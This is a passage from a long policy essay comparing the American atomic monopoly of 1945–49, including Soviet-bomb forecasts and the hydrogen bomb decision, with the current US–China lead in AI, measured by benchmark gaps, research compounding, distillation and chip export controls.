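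Groves's three forecasts of 1945 differ partly because he was answering slightly different questions. He told the War Department how long a Soviet project would take at a peacetime pace, and told the Senate how long it would take in complete secrecy. Stalin ran the project in great secrecy but at full speed, and finished it in less time than the low end of the range Groves gave the House of Representatives.

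### Why people with more secrets often did worse

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly, and that those with less access forecast the date more accurately. Unlike most forecasters, Groves knew how hard the industrial part was, because he had built the American plants, and how much of the world's uranium the Trust controlled. Physicists outside his inner circle tended to think that the main obstacle was the physics, which they had found manageable and knew their Soviet colleagues could do.

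According to Gordin, the physicists were right partly for the wrong reasons. Industry and uranium caused the worst delays, as Groves had predicted. But Groves did not account for Stalin's ability to force a ruined country to put the bomb first, using prison labour and machinery stripped from occupied Europe. Police terror could speed up mining and construction but not the physics, so the physicists' estimate of the time needed was closer.

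This account is persuasive for Groves but less so as a general rule. In 1944 Bush and Conant knew nearly everything Groves knew, and their forecast was only a year or two too early. Bethe was also an insider, having run the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Secret information seems to have misled forecasters mainly when it concerned the obstacles facing the Soviet Union and they had no equally solid information about Soviet efforts to overcome them. Groves knew a good deal about Soviet espionage but seems to have left it out of his forecasts.

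Institutional interests also influenced forecasts of the Soviet bomb. The air force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, favoured early dates, while the navy, which had reason to fear that it would soon be obsolete, favoured later ones. Each could find evidence for its view because nobody had agents inside the Soviet Union who could settle the matter.

Many forecasters said the Soviet bomb was five years away, and many were still saying so years later. Gordin explains that they rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a useful stockpile or a bomber that could reach Chicago. People who disagreed about the Soviet Union could therefore agree on the number, which made it look more reliable than it was. Because they were vague, forecasters could also repeat "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without having to admit a mistake. Gordin sees the same problems of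 secrecy and vagueness in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, where companies keep the secrets and forecasters do not agree on what they are predicting.

### How the CIA got it wrong

The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the new CIA in 1947, revised its forecast several times. Steury notes that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. The original range was 1950 to 1953, and its early end was wrong by only a few months. By December 1947 the analysts thought it almost certain that the Soviet Union could not produce a bomb before 1951. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum for Truman, changed the earliest date to mid-1950 but called that date only "remotely possible".

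The same memorandum said that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This was probably true, since the project was about to miss its target of the end of 1947. But the CIA did not know about that target, and a project could be badly behind it and still be years ahead of an American forecast.

The analysts' most serious mistake was to trust prewar geological surveys, which showed little uranium in the Soviet Union. Better evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany, where a chemical engineer reported in December 1946 that the plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for turning uranium ore into metal, and there was no plausible civilian use for so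 much of it. By one calculation, the shipments were enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

In June 1947 the analysts recognised that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a project of that size. They estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. By Oleynikov's figures, the first two Soviet reactors together needed fewer than 200 tons of uranium, so even the analysts' own estimate was more than enough for a first bomb. They had confused what the Soviet Union needed for a large arsenal with what it needed for one test.

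That report also contained the most accurate forecast the office ever made. As a worst case, the analysts supposed that the Soviet Union had just started a small pilot reactor and would progress as fast as the Americans had. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942 and the first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, thirty-one and a half months later. The same interval from June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit. If they had known that the Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, the same reasoning would have given 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, because the two projects met quite different delays. But the method was sound, and the analysts' mistake was to treat the American pace as the worst case instead of a likely one.

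As late as July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports another false assumption, that Soviet work had begun only after the war. In fact, Stalin had approved a small project in September 1942.

American intelligence had done much better against Germany. Houghton writes that in 1944 it correctly found that the Germans would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. It had the advantage that specialists could follow Allied troops into Europe, search laboratories and question scientists, which nobody could do in the Urals. The CIA also gave the Soviet bomb little attention, and none of the about eighty estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to it.

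### How Washington found out

The air force was nevertheless watching for a Soviet test. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, had made it responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions, and a provisional network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September that year, a weather reconnaissance B-29 flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. After it landed, a Geiger counter showed that the filters were radioactive. This was the network's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all come from natural events such as earthquakes.

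More aircraft collected samples, British crews picked up debris that had drifted north of Scotland, and the navy analysed rainwater from Alaska and Washington. On 9 September Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, gave Truman a cautious report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, as Burr wrote on the seventieth anniversary. Scientists at Tracerlab, a private contractor, and at Los Alamos then analysed the debris and concluded that it came from a plutonium bomb exploded in the last days of August. Bush and Oppenheimer were among the experts who reviewed the evidence and agreed.

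On 20 September, with this work almost finished, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb.

Truman announced the news three days later in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949). He spoke of an atomic explosion but did not say how the government knew about it. He added that the government had always taken the probability of such a development into account, which was true only in the sense that everyone had expected a Soviet bomb eventually. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the forecast had been off by only a few months. That was accurate for the "remotely possible" date but not for the one he had called most probable.

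The Soviet government had not planned to announce the test and did not know that the United States could detect one. Stalin wanted secrecy to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its own programme. In its reply to Truman, the Soviet government did not admit to a test and suggested that it had had the bomb since 1947. If the United States had not detected the test, American officials might have gone on planning around a monopoly that no longer existed.

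### Misjudging when an option expires

A government that overestimates how long its lead will last will tend to hold on to its options too long. Take the invented deal from the start, worth 60 if the leader signs now and 100 if it waits two years, with a burden of 10 for staying ahead. Suppose the leader decides in July 1948, and the rival will refuse any deal once it has its own bomb. A reader of the CIA's memorandum might have put the chance of a Soviet bomb by July 1950 at 5 per cent. Waiting would then seem to be worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85, compared with 60 for signing, so the government should wait. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb thirteen months later, so the government would have lost the deal and been left with a loss of 10.

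The loss from the bad forecasts was probably smaller than this example suggests. By July 1948 the United States had little left to trade, since the talks on international control had been hopeless for more than a year. A correct forecast also would not have made a preventive war easier to win. It might have made more difference to defence. Truman was holding military budgets down in 1947, and knowing then that the monopoly had two years to run would have given him a strong argument for spending earlier on air defences and the army.

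Expecting the Soviet bomb too early was also dangerous. An official who trusted Bush and Conant's figure would have expected it by 1948 at the latest, and might have found Russell's ultimatum or Churchill's more tempting as the date approached. A leader that does not know when its lead will end should therefore choose which date to plan for separately for each option. Planning for the earliest plausible date makes sense if acting early sacrifices little and is easy to reverse, as with a first conversation with Moscow, but it is a bad rule for starting a war.

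### Did American conduct speed up the Soviet effort?

American conduct almost certainly sped up the Soviet project in August 1945. In May Kurchatov and Beria had wanted a few hundred more people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin issued an edict giving them first claim on the resources of the whole economy. According to a history published by the Wilson Center, the events of 1945 forced the Soviet leadership into emergency measures. Three Soviet participants at Potsdam remembered Stalin saying in July, after Truman hinted at a new weapon, that the project would have to go faster. If their memoirs are right, he was already worried before Hiroshima, but no July order to speed up the work survives, and he issued the edict only after seeing what the bomb could do.

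Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he began his research agreeing with Bohr about openness and ended it disagreeing. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that the United States was building a bomb and knew the Soviet Union was working on one too. Telling him might have left less bitterness between the two governments, but Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

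It is much harder to show that anything the United States did after August 1945 brought the Soviet test forward. Soviet intelligence knew that the Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, which must have confirmed Stalin's suspicions. But he had already ordered a search for uranium at home and abroad in his first edict, nearly a year before the Bikini tests and the secrecy law could have provoked him further. From then on, supplies of uranium and plutonium limited the project's speed. A friendlier American policy might conceivably have persuaded him to spend less on the bomb while his people were going hungry, though nothing he is known to have said to Kurchatov or Beria suggests this.

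## The American response to the Soviet test: the hydrogen bomb and rearmament

The Soviet test had a much clearer effect on American policy. On 5 October 1949, twelve days after Truman announced the test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a "quantum jump" in the commission's planning. He wanted to spend as much talent and money on a hydrogen bomb as the first atomic bombs had taken, if necessary, and called this the way to stay ahead. American physicists had been discussing the weapon since 1942, but they did little work on it while the monopoly lasted. Edward Teller, the physicist who most wanted to build it, counted a total of about eleven months of work on the project by senior physicists between 1947 and 1949, including two months of his own (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*).

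An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, the joining of nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The designs of 1949 also needed tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors. An atomic bomb has a practical size limit because too much fissile material in one place starts a chain reaction by itself. Deuterium is cheap and doesn't fuse until it is extremely hot, so a designer can keep adding more. The commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel chaired by Oppenheimer, expected a hydrogen bomb to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles.

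### The advice of October 1949

Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October, and none of them supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. But only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked, and they thought that using such a weapon would mean choosing to exterminate civilians. Instead, they wanted the United States to study building more plants for fissile material and to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

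They also doubted that the hydrogen bomb would add much military strength. In December Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee, argued that thirty atomic bombs would do the same job as one hydrogen bomb on any realistic target. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area, and few targets were that large. Each hydrogen bomb would use up enough material and reactor time to make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other expenses, DuBridge reckoned that destroying the same target with a hydrogen bomb would still cost a third to a half as much as with atomic bombs.

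Six members, among them Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if Stalin built one and used it, the United States could reply about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. Acheson, by now secretary of state, could not see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example, and Oppenheimer and Conant never gave him a good answer.

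The other two were Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and Isidor Rabi, another Nobel laureate in physics. They made the renunciation conditional and proposed inviting all countries to pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect a test by another power and could retaliate with its atomic bombs if necessary.

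Their pledge avoided two of the difficulties that had defeated the Baruch Plan. It would not have required inspectors inside the Soviet Union, because a hydrogen bomb had to be tested before anyone could rely on it, and American aircraft had just shown that they could detect a nuclear explosion. Neither side would have had to give up a weapon first, because neither had a hydrogen bomb. But the sacrifice was not quite equal, since the pledge would have left the United States far ahead in atomic bombs. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez warned that month that this lead gave the Soviet Union every incentive to concentrate on the hydrogen bomb.

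### The case for building it

Teller told his colleagues at Los Alamos that Soviet progress was at least comparable to American progress, and that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first, "our situation will be hopeless". In a more measured memorandum of 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the weapon "intolerable" and pointed out that an American decision not to build it would not stop anyone else. They also thought the bomb might deter war and would give them more flexibility in planning one.

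Two days later, Strauss argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the country should be as well armed as any possible enemy. He did not expect Moscow to believe the United States if it renounced the hydrogen bomb, and he thought Moscow might see hostile intent if Washington reversed that decision during a crisis. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, rejected the moral distinction between hydrogen and atomic bombs. He asked Truman what difference it made whether one hydrogen bomb or 143 atomic bombs burned the same thousand square miles.

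Strauss and the Joint Chiefs argued only against unilateral renunciation. Their arguments were good against the committee's majority, who asked the United States to hold back alone, but much weaker against Fermi and Rabi, whose proposed pledge would also have bound the Soviet Union and would have lapsed if the Soviets refused it or tested a weapon.

### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the bomb. Truman then asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, to advise him. Johnson strongly favoured the bomb and Lilienthal strongly opposed it. After one angry meeting, Acheson negotiated with them separately. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, studied the decision for The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found that the three men's staff never examined the idea of a mutual pledge, and that nobody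 seems to have asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further.

On 31 January 1950 the three men took Truman a recommendation to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. By one account, he asked whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that the commission would "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) forbade the release of any further official information about the project without his approval. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

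In an opinion poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent supported building the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it. But about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with Moscow before deciding.

The design that Teller had promoted turned out to be hopeless. In November 1950 the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, warned Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean forgoing 100 to 150 atomic bombs. Then in March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel instead of just heating it. This made the weapon practical and fairly cheap, and Oppenheimer, who called the idea "technically sweet", now supported the work. The committee had been right about the design it considered, but DuBridge's calculation was out of date within eighteen months.

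### The proposal to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1952, with the first full test only months away, Bush revived something close to the Fermi-Rabi pledge. He was serving with Oppenheimer on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record him suggesting on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Washington would not have to inspect Soviet territory to learn whether Moscow kept its word. He offered this as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

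John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that an agreement without inspection would undermine the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first. The United States had taken that position in 1946 because nobody could otherwise detect a secret bomb factory. In 1952 Ferguson was using it to argue against a ban that did not need inspectors.

Bush also took his case for delay to Acheson, who thought the test had too much momentum to stop. In September, according to a memorandum from Acheson's office in the Truman Library (1952), members of the panel were still wondering whether to submit a report at all, because it might leak. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test to seek a ban, and it went ahead on 1 November, three days before the presidential election.

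| Date | Country | Device | Yield in megatons (millions of tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | First full hydrogen explosion, from a device far too heavy for a bomber | 10 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Intermediate type, with limited power | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Design suitable for a bomb that aircraft could carry | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 |

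### Was a chance missed?

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two courses his advisers gave him, but that they should have given him a third, a ban on hydrogen tests. A ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue, but it had to come before the first test. Bundy thinks a great opportunity may have been missed because nobody explored this option, though he does not claim that Stalin would have accepted it. He blames the failure to explore it on secrecy, narrow staff work and the personal hostility between the two camps.

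Galison and Bernstein also see the Fermi-Rabi pledge as a middle way, but they consider Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his inclinations, his fear of Congress and his trust in Acheson. The two assessments are compatible, because a president under that much pressure was unlikely to look for an alternative himself, which made it more important for an adviser to bring him one.

The Soviet side gives less reason for hope. A group of Soviet physicists under Igor Tamm had begun work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, before either government had tested the other's intentions. Andrei Sakharov, a member of the group, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. But he was writing about unilateral restraint, and a formal offer that Moscow had to accept or reject in public would have been harder to exploit.

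The offer would have been fairly safe to make. After Teller and Ulam's report, the Americans took almost twenty months to produce a first explosion and another sixteen to produce a usable design. If they had confined themselves to theory until they detected the Soviet test of August 1953, and had then worked at the same pace, they would have had the explosion in about April 1955 and the design in about August 1956. That would have been nine months after the Soviet Union dropped its first full hydrogen bomb, but the Americans would still have had thousands of atomic bombs during those months.

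The physicist Herbert York made a much more careful comparison and reached a more optimistic conclusion: the United States could have stayed essentially level even if it had done nothing until the Soviet test. Bundy accepts this on technical grounds, but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had seemed to break through first. This political danger would have been serious after a unilateral renunciation, but smaller if Moscow had visibly broken a pledge.

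### NSC 68's case for rearmament

On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs. Nitze and his colleagues delivered the review, NSC 68, in April. They rejected preventive war, so they needed another way to deal with the shrinking American advantage.

Nitze and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union aimed to dominate the world. They estimated that within four or five years it would have enough atomic bombs for a devastating surprise attack on the United States. American atomic weapons would then do less to offset the larger Soviet army. If Soviet forces or their allies attacked somewhere, a United States with few other forces would have to choose between giving way and starting a global war. Nitze and his colleagues therefore wanted a rapid build-up of land, sea and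 air forces, along with more atomic weapons. They argued that stronger conventional forces would give a president more options, including resisting a local attack without using the bomb.

NSC 68 did not include a cost estimate. Nitze had about 50 billion dollars a year in mind, more than three times what Truman was then allowing the armed forces, and he admitted in 1953 that other officials would not have endorsed the paper if it had contained that figure. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he also dismissed the worry that a build-up might frighten Moscow into one of its own. He believed that American weakness had invited the Japanese attack in 1941 and would invite a Soviet one.

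The weakest point of NSC 68 was its timetable. Nitze's group had good reason to expect the Soviet arsenal to grow, but much less reason to treat the year in which an attack became possible as the year of greatest danger. President Eisenhower's government dropped that idea in 1953, judging that Moscow was unlikely to start a general war soon. By then the United States had already built up its forces, and its defence budget had roughly tripled since 1950.

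### From monopoly to superiority

The hydrogen bomb project fits well with the idea that a state that loses one lead immediately seeks another. The project had occupied a few people part-time during the monopoly, and it became a national priority within five months of the Soviet test. Truman also ordered a substantial increase in fissile material production in the autumn of 1949, and two more by January 1952.

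Rearmament was less clearly a response to the Soviet test. Truman did not commit himself to paying for it until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, almost ten months after the test. The Soviet bomb also did little to cause that war. Stalin agreed on 30 January 1950 to support the invasion, but Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more to him than his own tiny arsenal. The bomb may have had more influence on the Chinese. When they debated in autumn 1950 whether to enter the war, those in favour argued that their alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would keep the Americans from using atomic weapons against them.

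Meanwhile the American arsenal grew faster than it ever had during the monopoly. Official figures give 299 weapons in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953, while Njolstad puts the total above a thousand by the end of 1952. The weapons also improved, and by 1952 they included artillery shells, bombs for smaller aircraft and, for attacking cities, a bomb about ten times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union started with a handful of bombs and had no bases close to the United States, whereas American bombers could fly from Europe, Asia and North Africa.

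The end of the monopoly therefore closed fewer options than Teller and Strauss had feared. The United States could still protect Western Europe with the threat of atomic war, and it could do far more damage to the Soviet Union in 1953 than in 1949. Truman did not seriously consider using the bomb in Korea, but his officials' main reasons against it were a lack of good targets, the objections of allies and the risk of a wider war. All three would have applied even if the Soviet Union had had no bomb, though a wider war would have been less frightening.

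Nuclear superiority could not make American cities safe again. By 1962 the United States had over 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300, according to the figures Holloway uses, a lead of about eight to one. But a president considering war had to think about how many Soviet weapons might get through, and even a small fraction of them could have killed tens of millions of Americans. Eisenhower had recognised the danger by July 1955, when he told the Soviet leaders at Geneva that a major war would destroy the Northern Hemisphere.

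There was still a chance to keep hydrogen bombs out of both arsenals after the monopoly ended. If anything, the Soviet test made a mutual ban easier to propose, because each government now had reason to fear what the other might build next. The United States could have proposed one from a position of great strength for the next three years, until it ended that possibility with its own test in November 1952.

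## How an AI lead differs from the atomic monopoly

After August 1949 the United States was still ahead, but the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb too. The American lead in AI has been like that from the start, because Chinese companies also build advanced models and are only months behind. In that respect it is weaker than the atomic monopoly. But AI is useful in ways the bomb was not, and some of the differences favour the leader.

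### How long the lead is

Evaluators usually measure the AI lead by how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compares individual Chinese models with earlier American ones, for instance in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its British counterpart, AISI, published a similar comparison of hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese.

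| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Anthropic | Leading Chinese and American models, May 2026 | At least several months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
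| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, so on these figures the AI lead is between a twelfth and a sixth as long. Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, and delegates voted on it more than six months later, in December. A lead as long as today's might have run out by then. The shorter lead leaves the United States with fewer options than it had in 1946.

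Forecasts of America's AI lead over China have varied widely. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) treated the two countries as level. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the gap could shrink to weeks. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it might grow to nine months.

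The usual measure can also mislead a leader considering a pause. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate, but it is the one that matters for a pause. Suppose the follower is eight units behind, and the leader has been gaining two units a month and the follower one. The leader was at the follower's level four months ago, but if it stopped today, the follower would need eight months to catch up.

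Something like this may have happened in 2026. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI scored several leading Chinese models at about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, a gap of about nine points. American models had first passed 145 in April, so the Chinese models were about eight months behind. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at eight points but only four months. If the two comparisons are roughly equivalent, the follower was about as far behind in points as before, and the gap in months shrank because the leaders were moving faster. This is only suggestive, because the scores have error margins of several points and some open-weight models are American.

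### A lead of degree

The atomic monopoly ended on a single morning in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. The AI lead will probably not end so clearly, because one country can be ahead in one skill and behind in another. The Decoder reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of code for web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5. It also reported that Kimi K3 solved only about 39 per cent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some American models scored close to 90 per cent.

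The difference in hacking was even larger. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the two governments' testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a user who kept trying could sometimes get the result that the leading American models got more reliably.

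An uneven lead is harder to bargain with. Stalin knew that he had no atomic bomb. Chinese leaders can conclude from the coding results that they are level, or from the hacking results that they are far behind. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal depends on their recognising that they cannot win, and mixed evidence gives them less reason to do so.

Gradual agreements are easier to design when the lead is a matter of degree. In 1946 the United States could either keep its bombs or give them up, so every timetable for the Baruch Plan had a step at which one side took a large risk. Two AI powers could agree to limit one dangerous capability, or to delay only models above a certain level, without either giving up everything it had. This gives the leader an option that Truman lacked, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

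### Compounding and copying

Unlike atomic bombs, AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic argues that a country with more chips and computing capacity can run more experiments and find better methods. As models take over more of the research, those methods should produce models that are even better at research. Aschenbrenner expects the same process to turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one.

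Some evidence now supports the first part of this argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

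A speed-up at one American company does not by itself widen America's lead. Chinese researchers can use AI too, including American models. They can also copy through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Anthropic's models.

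The role of copying is disputed. Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly where the earlier Chinese trend predicted. A sudden theft would have produced a jump. But steady copying could be part of the trend itself, so the score does not show that Moonshot built the model without copying.

A small model shows what the argument turns on. Let *g* be the gap, measured in months of the follower's progress. Each month the leader gains a fixed amount *b* because it has more chips, and a further *ag* because its better models speed up its research. It loses *cg* because the follower copies, and has more to copy when the gap is large. The monthly change in the gap is then

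*b* + (*a* − *c*)*g*.

If copying is stronger than compounding (*c* > *a*), the gap settles at *b*/(*c* − *a*). With invented values of *b* = 0.4, *a* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, that is eight months. If a crackdown on distillation lowers *c* to 0.07, the gap settles at 20 months, which is within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months. If *c* falls to 0.05 or below, the gap never stops growing.

The stable gap since 2023 suggests that copying and independent Chinese work have so far offset any compounding. This may change, since most of the acceleration that METR measured came after October 2025. In the model, a government could also easily misjudge its position, because when *a* is close to *c*, a small error in estimating either one can make a lead that will keep growing look like one that will level off, or the reverse.

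Soviet spies also copied from the Manhattan Project, but they got much less after the war. An AI company exposes its work whenever it sells access to a new model. It can limit copying by keeping its best models to itself, but then it loses customers and the income that pays for the next model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. His 2022 study of the Manhattan Project appears in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

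If the leader's AI advances compound faster than its rival can copy them, the leader can wait while its advantage keeps growing, an option Truman never had with the atomic monopoly. Otherwise, it has only a short and roughly constant head start.

### Chips as the choke point

Chips are the nearest thing in AI to uranium in the 1940s. American export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the overall American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and considers it much more important than a few months' lead in research.

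Chip controls are probably harder to defeat than the attempt to buy up the world's uranium. Soviet geologists could find new ore, but Chinese companies have to learn to make advanced chips, along with the specialised memory and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Chinese companies can still get around American controls on chip exports. In Anthropic's account, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China. Chinese companies also train models in data centres in South-East Asia, because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

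The larger difficulty is that a follower may not need much compute to stay close. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model of November 2025 with about an eightieth of the computation that xAI had used for Grok 3, released nine months earlier, yet Kimi scored six points higher. Part of the reduction came from better methods, and some may have come from distillation. Inferring from a nine-to-one advantage that China cannot train a competitive model would repeat the American analysts' mistake about Soviet uranium, which was too scarce for a large arsenal but sufficient for a first bomb.

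A lead in compute is more useful after training, because compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once. If two countries have equally good models but one has nine times the compute, that country can run roughly nine times as many AI researchers and workers. Parrack argues that this gap will matter more as AI does more of the work, and that the United States therefore has room to slow its research somewhat.

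He lists several weak points in his argument. China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If four companies split the nine American units equally, each would have 2.25, only a little over twice the Chinese total. Export controls might also fail during an American slowdown, and the United States would then have given up research time and lost its advantage in chips.

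Some critics say that the controls will only drive China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in that industry years before the controls began. That spending shows that China wanted independence anyway, but the controls may still have strengthened its determination. Anthropic also benefits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, so its confidence in the policy deserves some caution.

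On balance, control over chips gives the leader more options than control over uranium did. Chip controls slow the rival, and the leader can also relax them in stages as part of a bargain. Groves could hardly have done the same with his uranium purchasing programme, because he was trying to keep it secret.

### Uses short of war

An AI lead gives its holder more options than the atomic monopoly did, because AI is useful every day. Truman could threaten to use the bomb or keep it in reserve. With an AI lead, a company can sell its models, and a government can use them in research, administration and defence without threatening anybody.

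An AI leader can use even a few months to make software more secure. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. American leaders in 1945 had no comparable way to protect their cities while the Soviet Union built its bomb.

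The preparation time ends for everyone at once if the follower publishes its model's weights. The Soviet test showed that one more government had the bomb, but anybody with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. AISI also found that open-weight models cost less to use. One full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open-weight.

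Because AI has peacetime uses, a country can also lead in models and still fall behind in what matters. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on things other than raw capability. By April 2026, China was already ahead in patents, publications and industrial robots, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), which reported on a Stanford survey.

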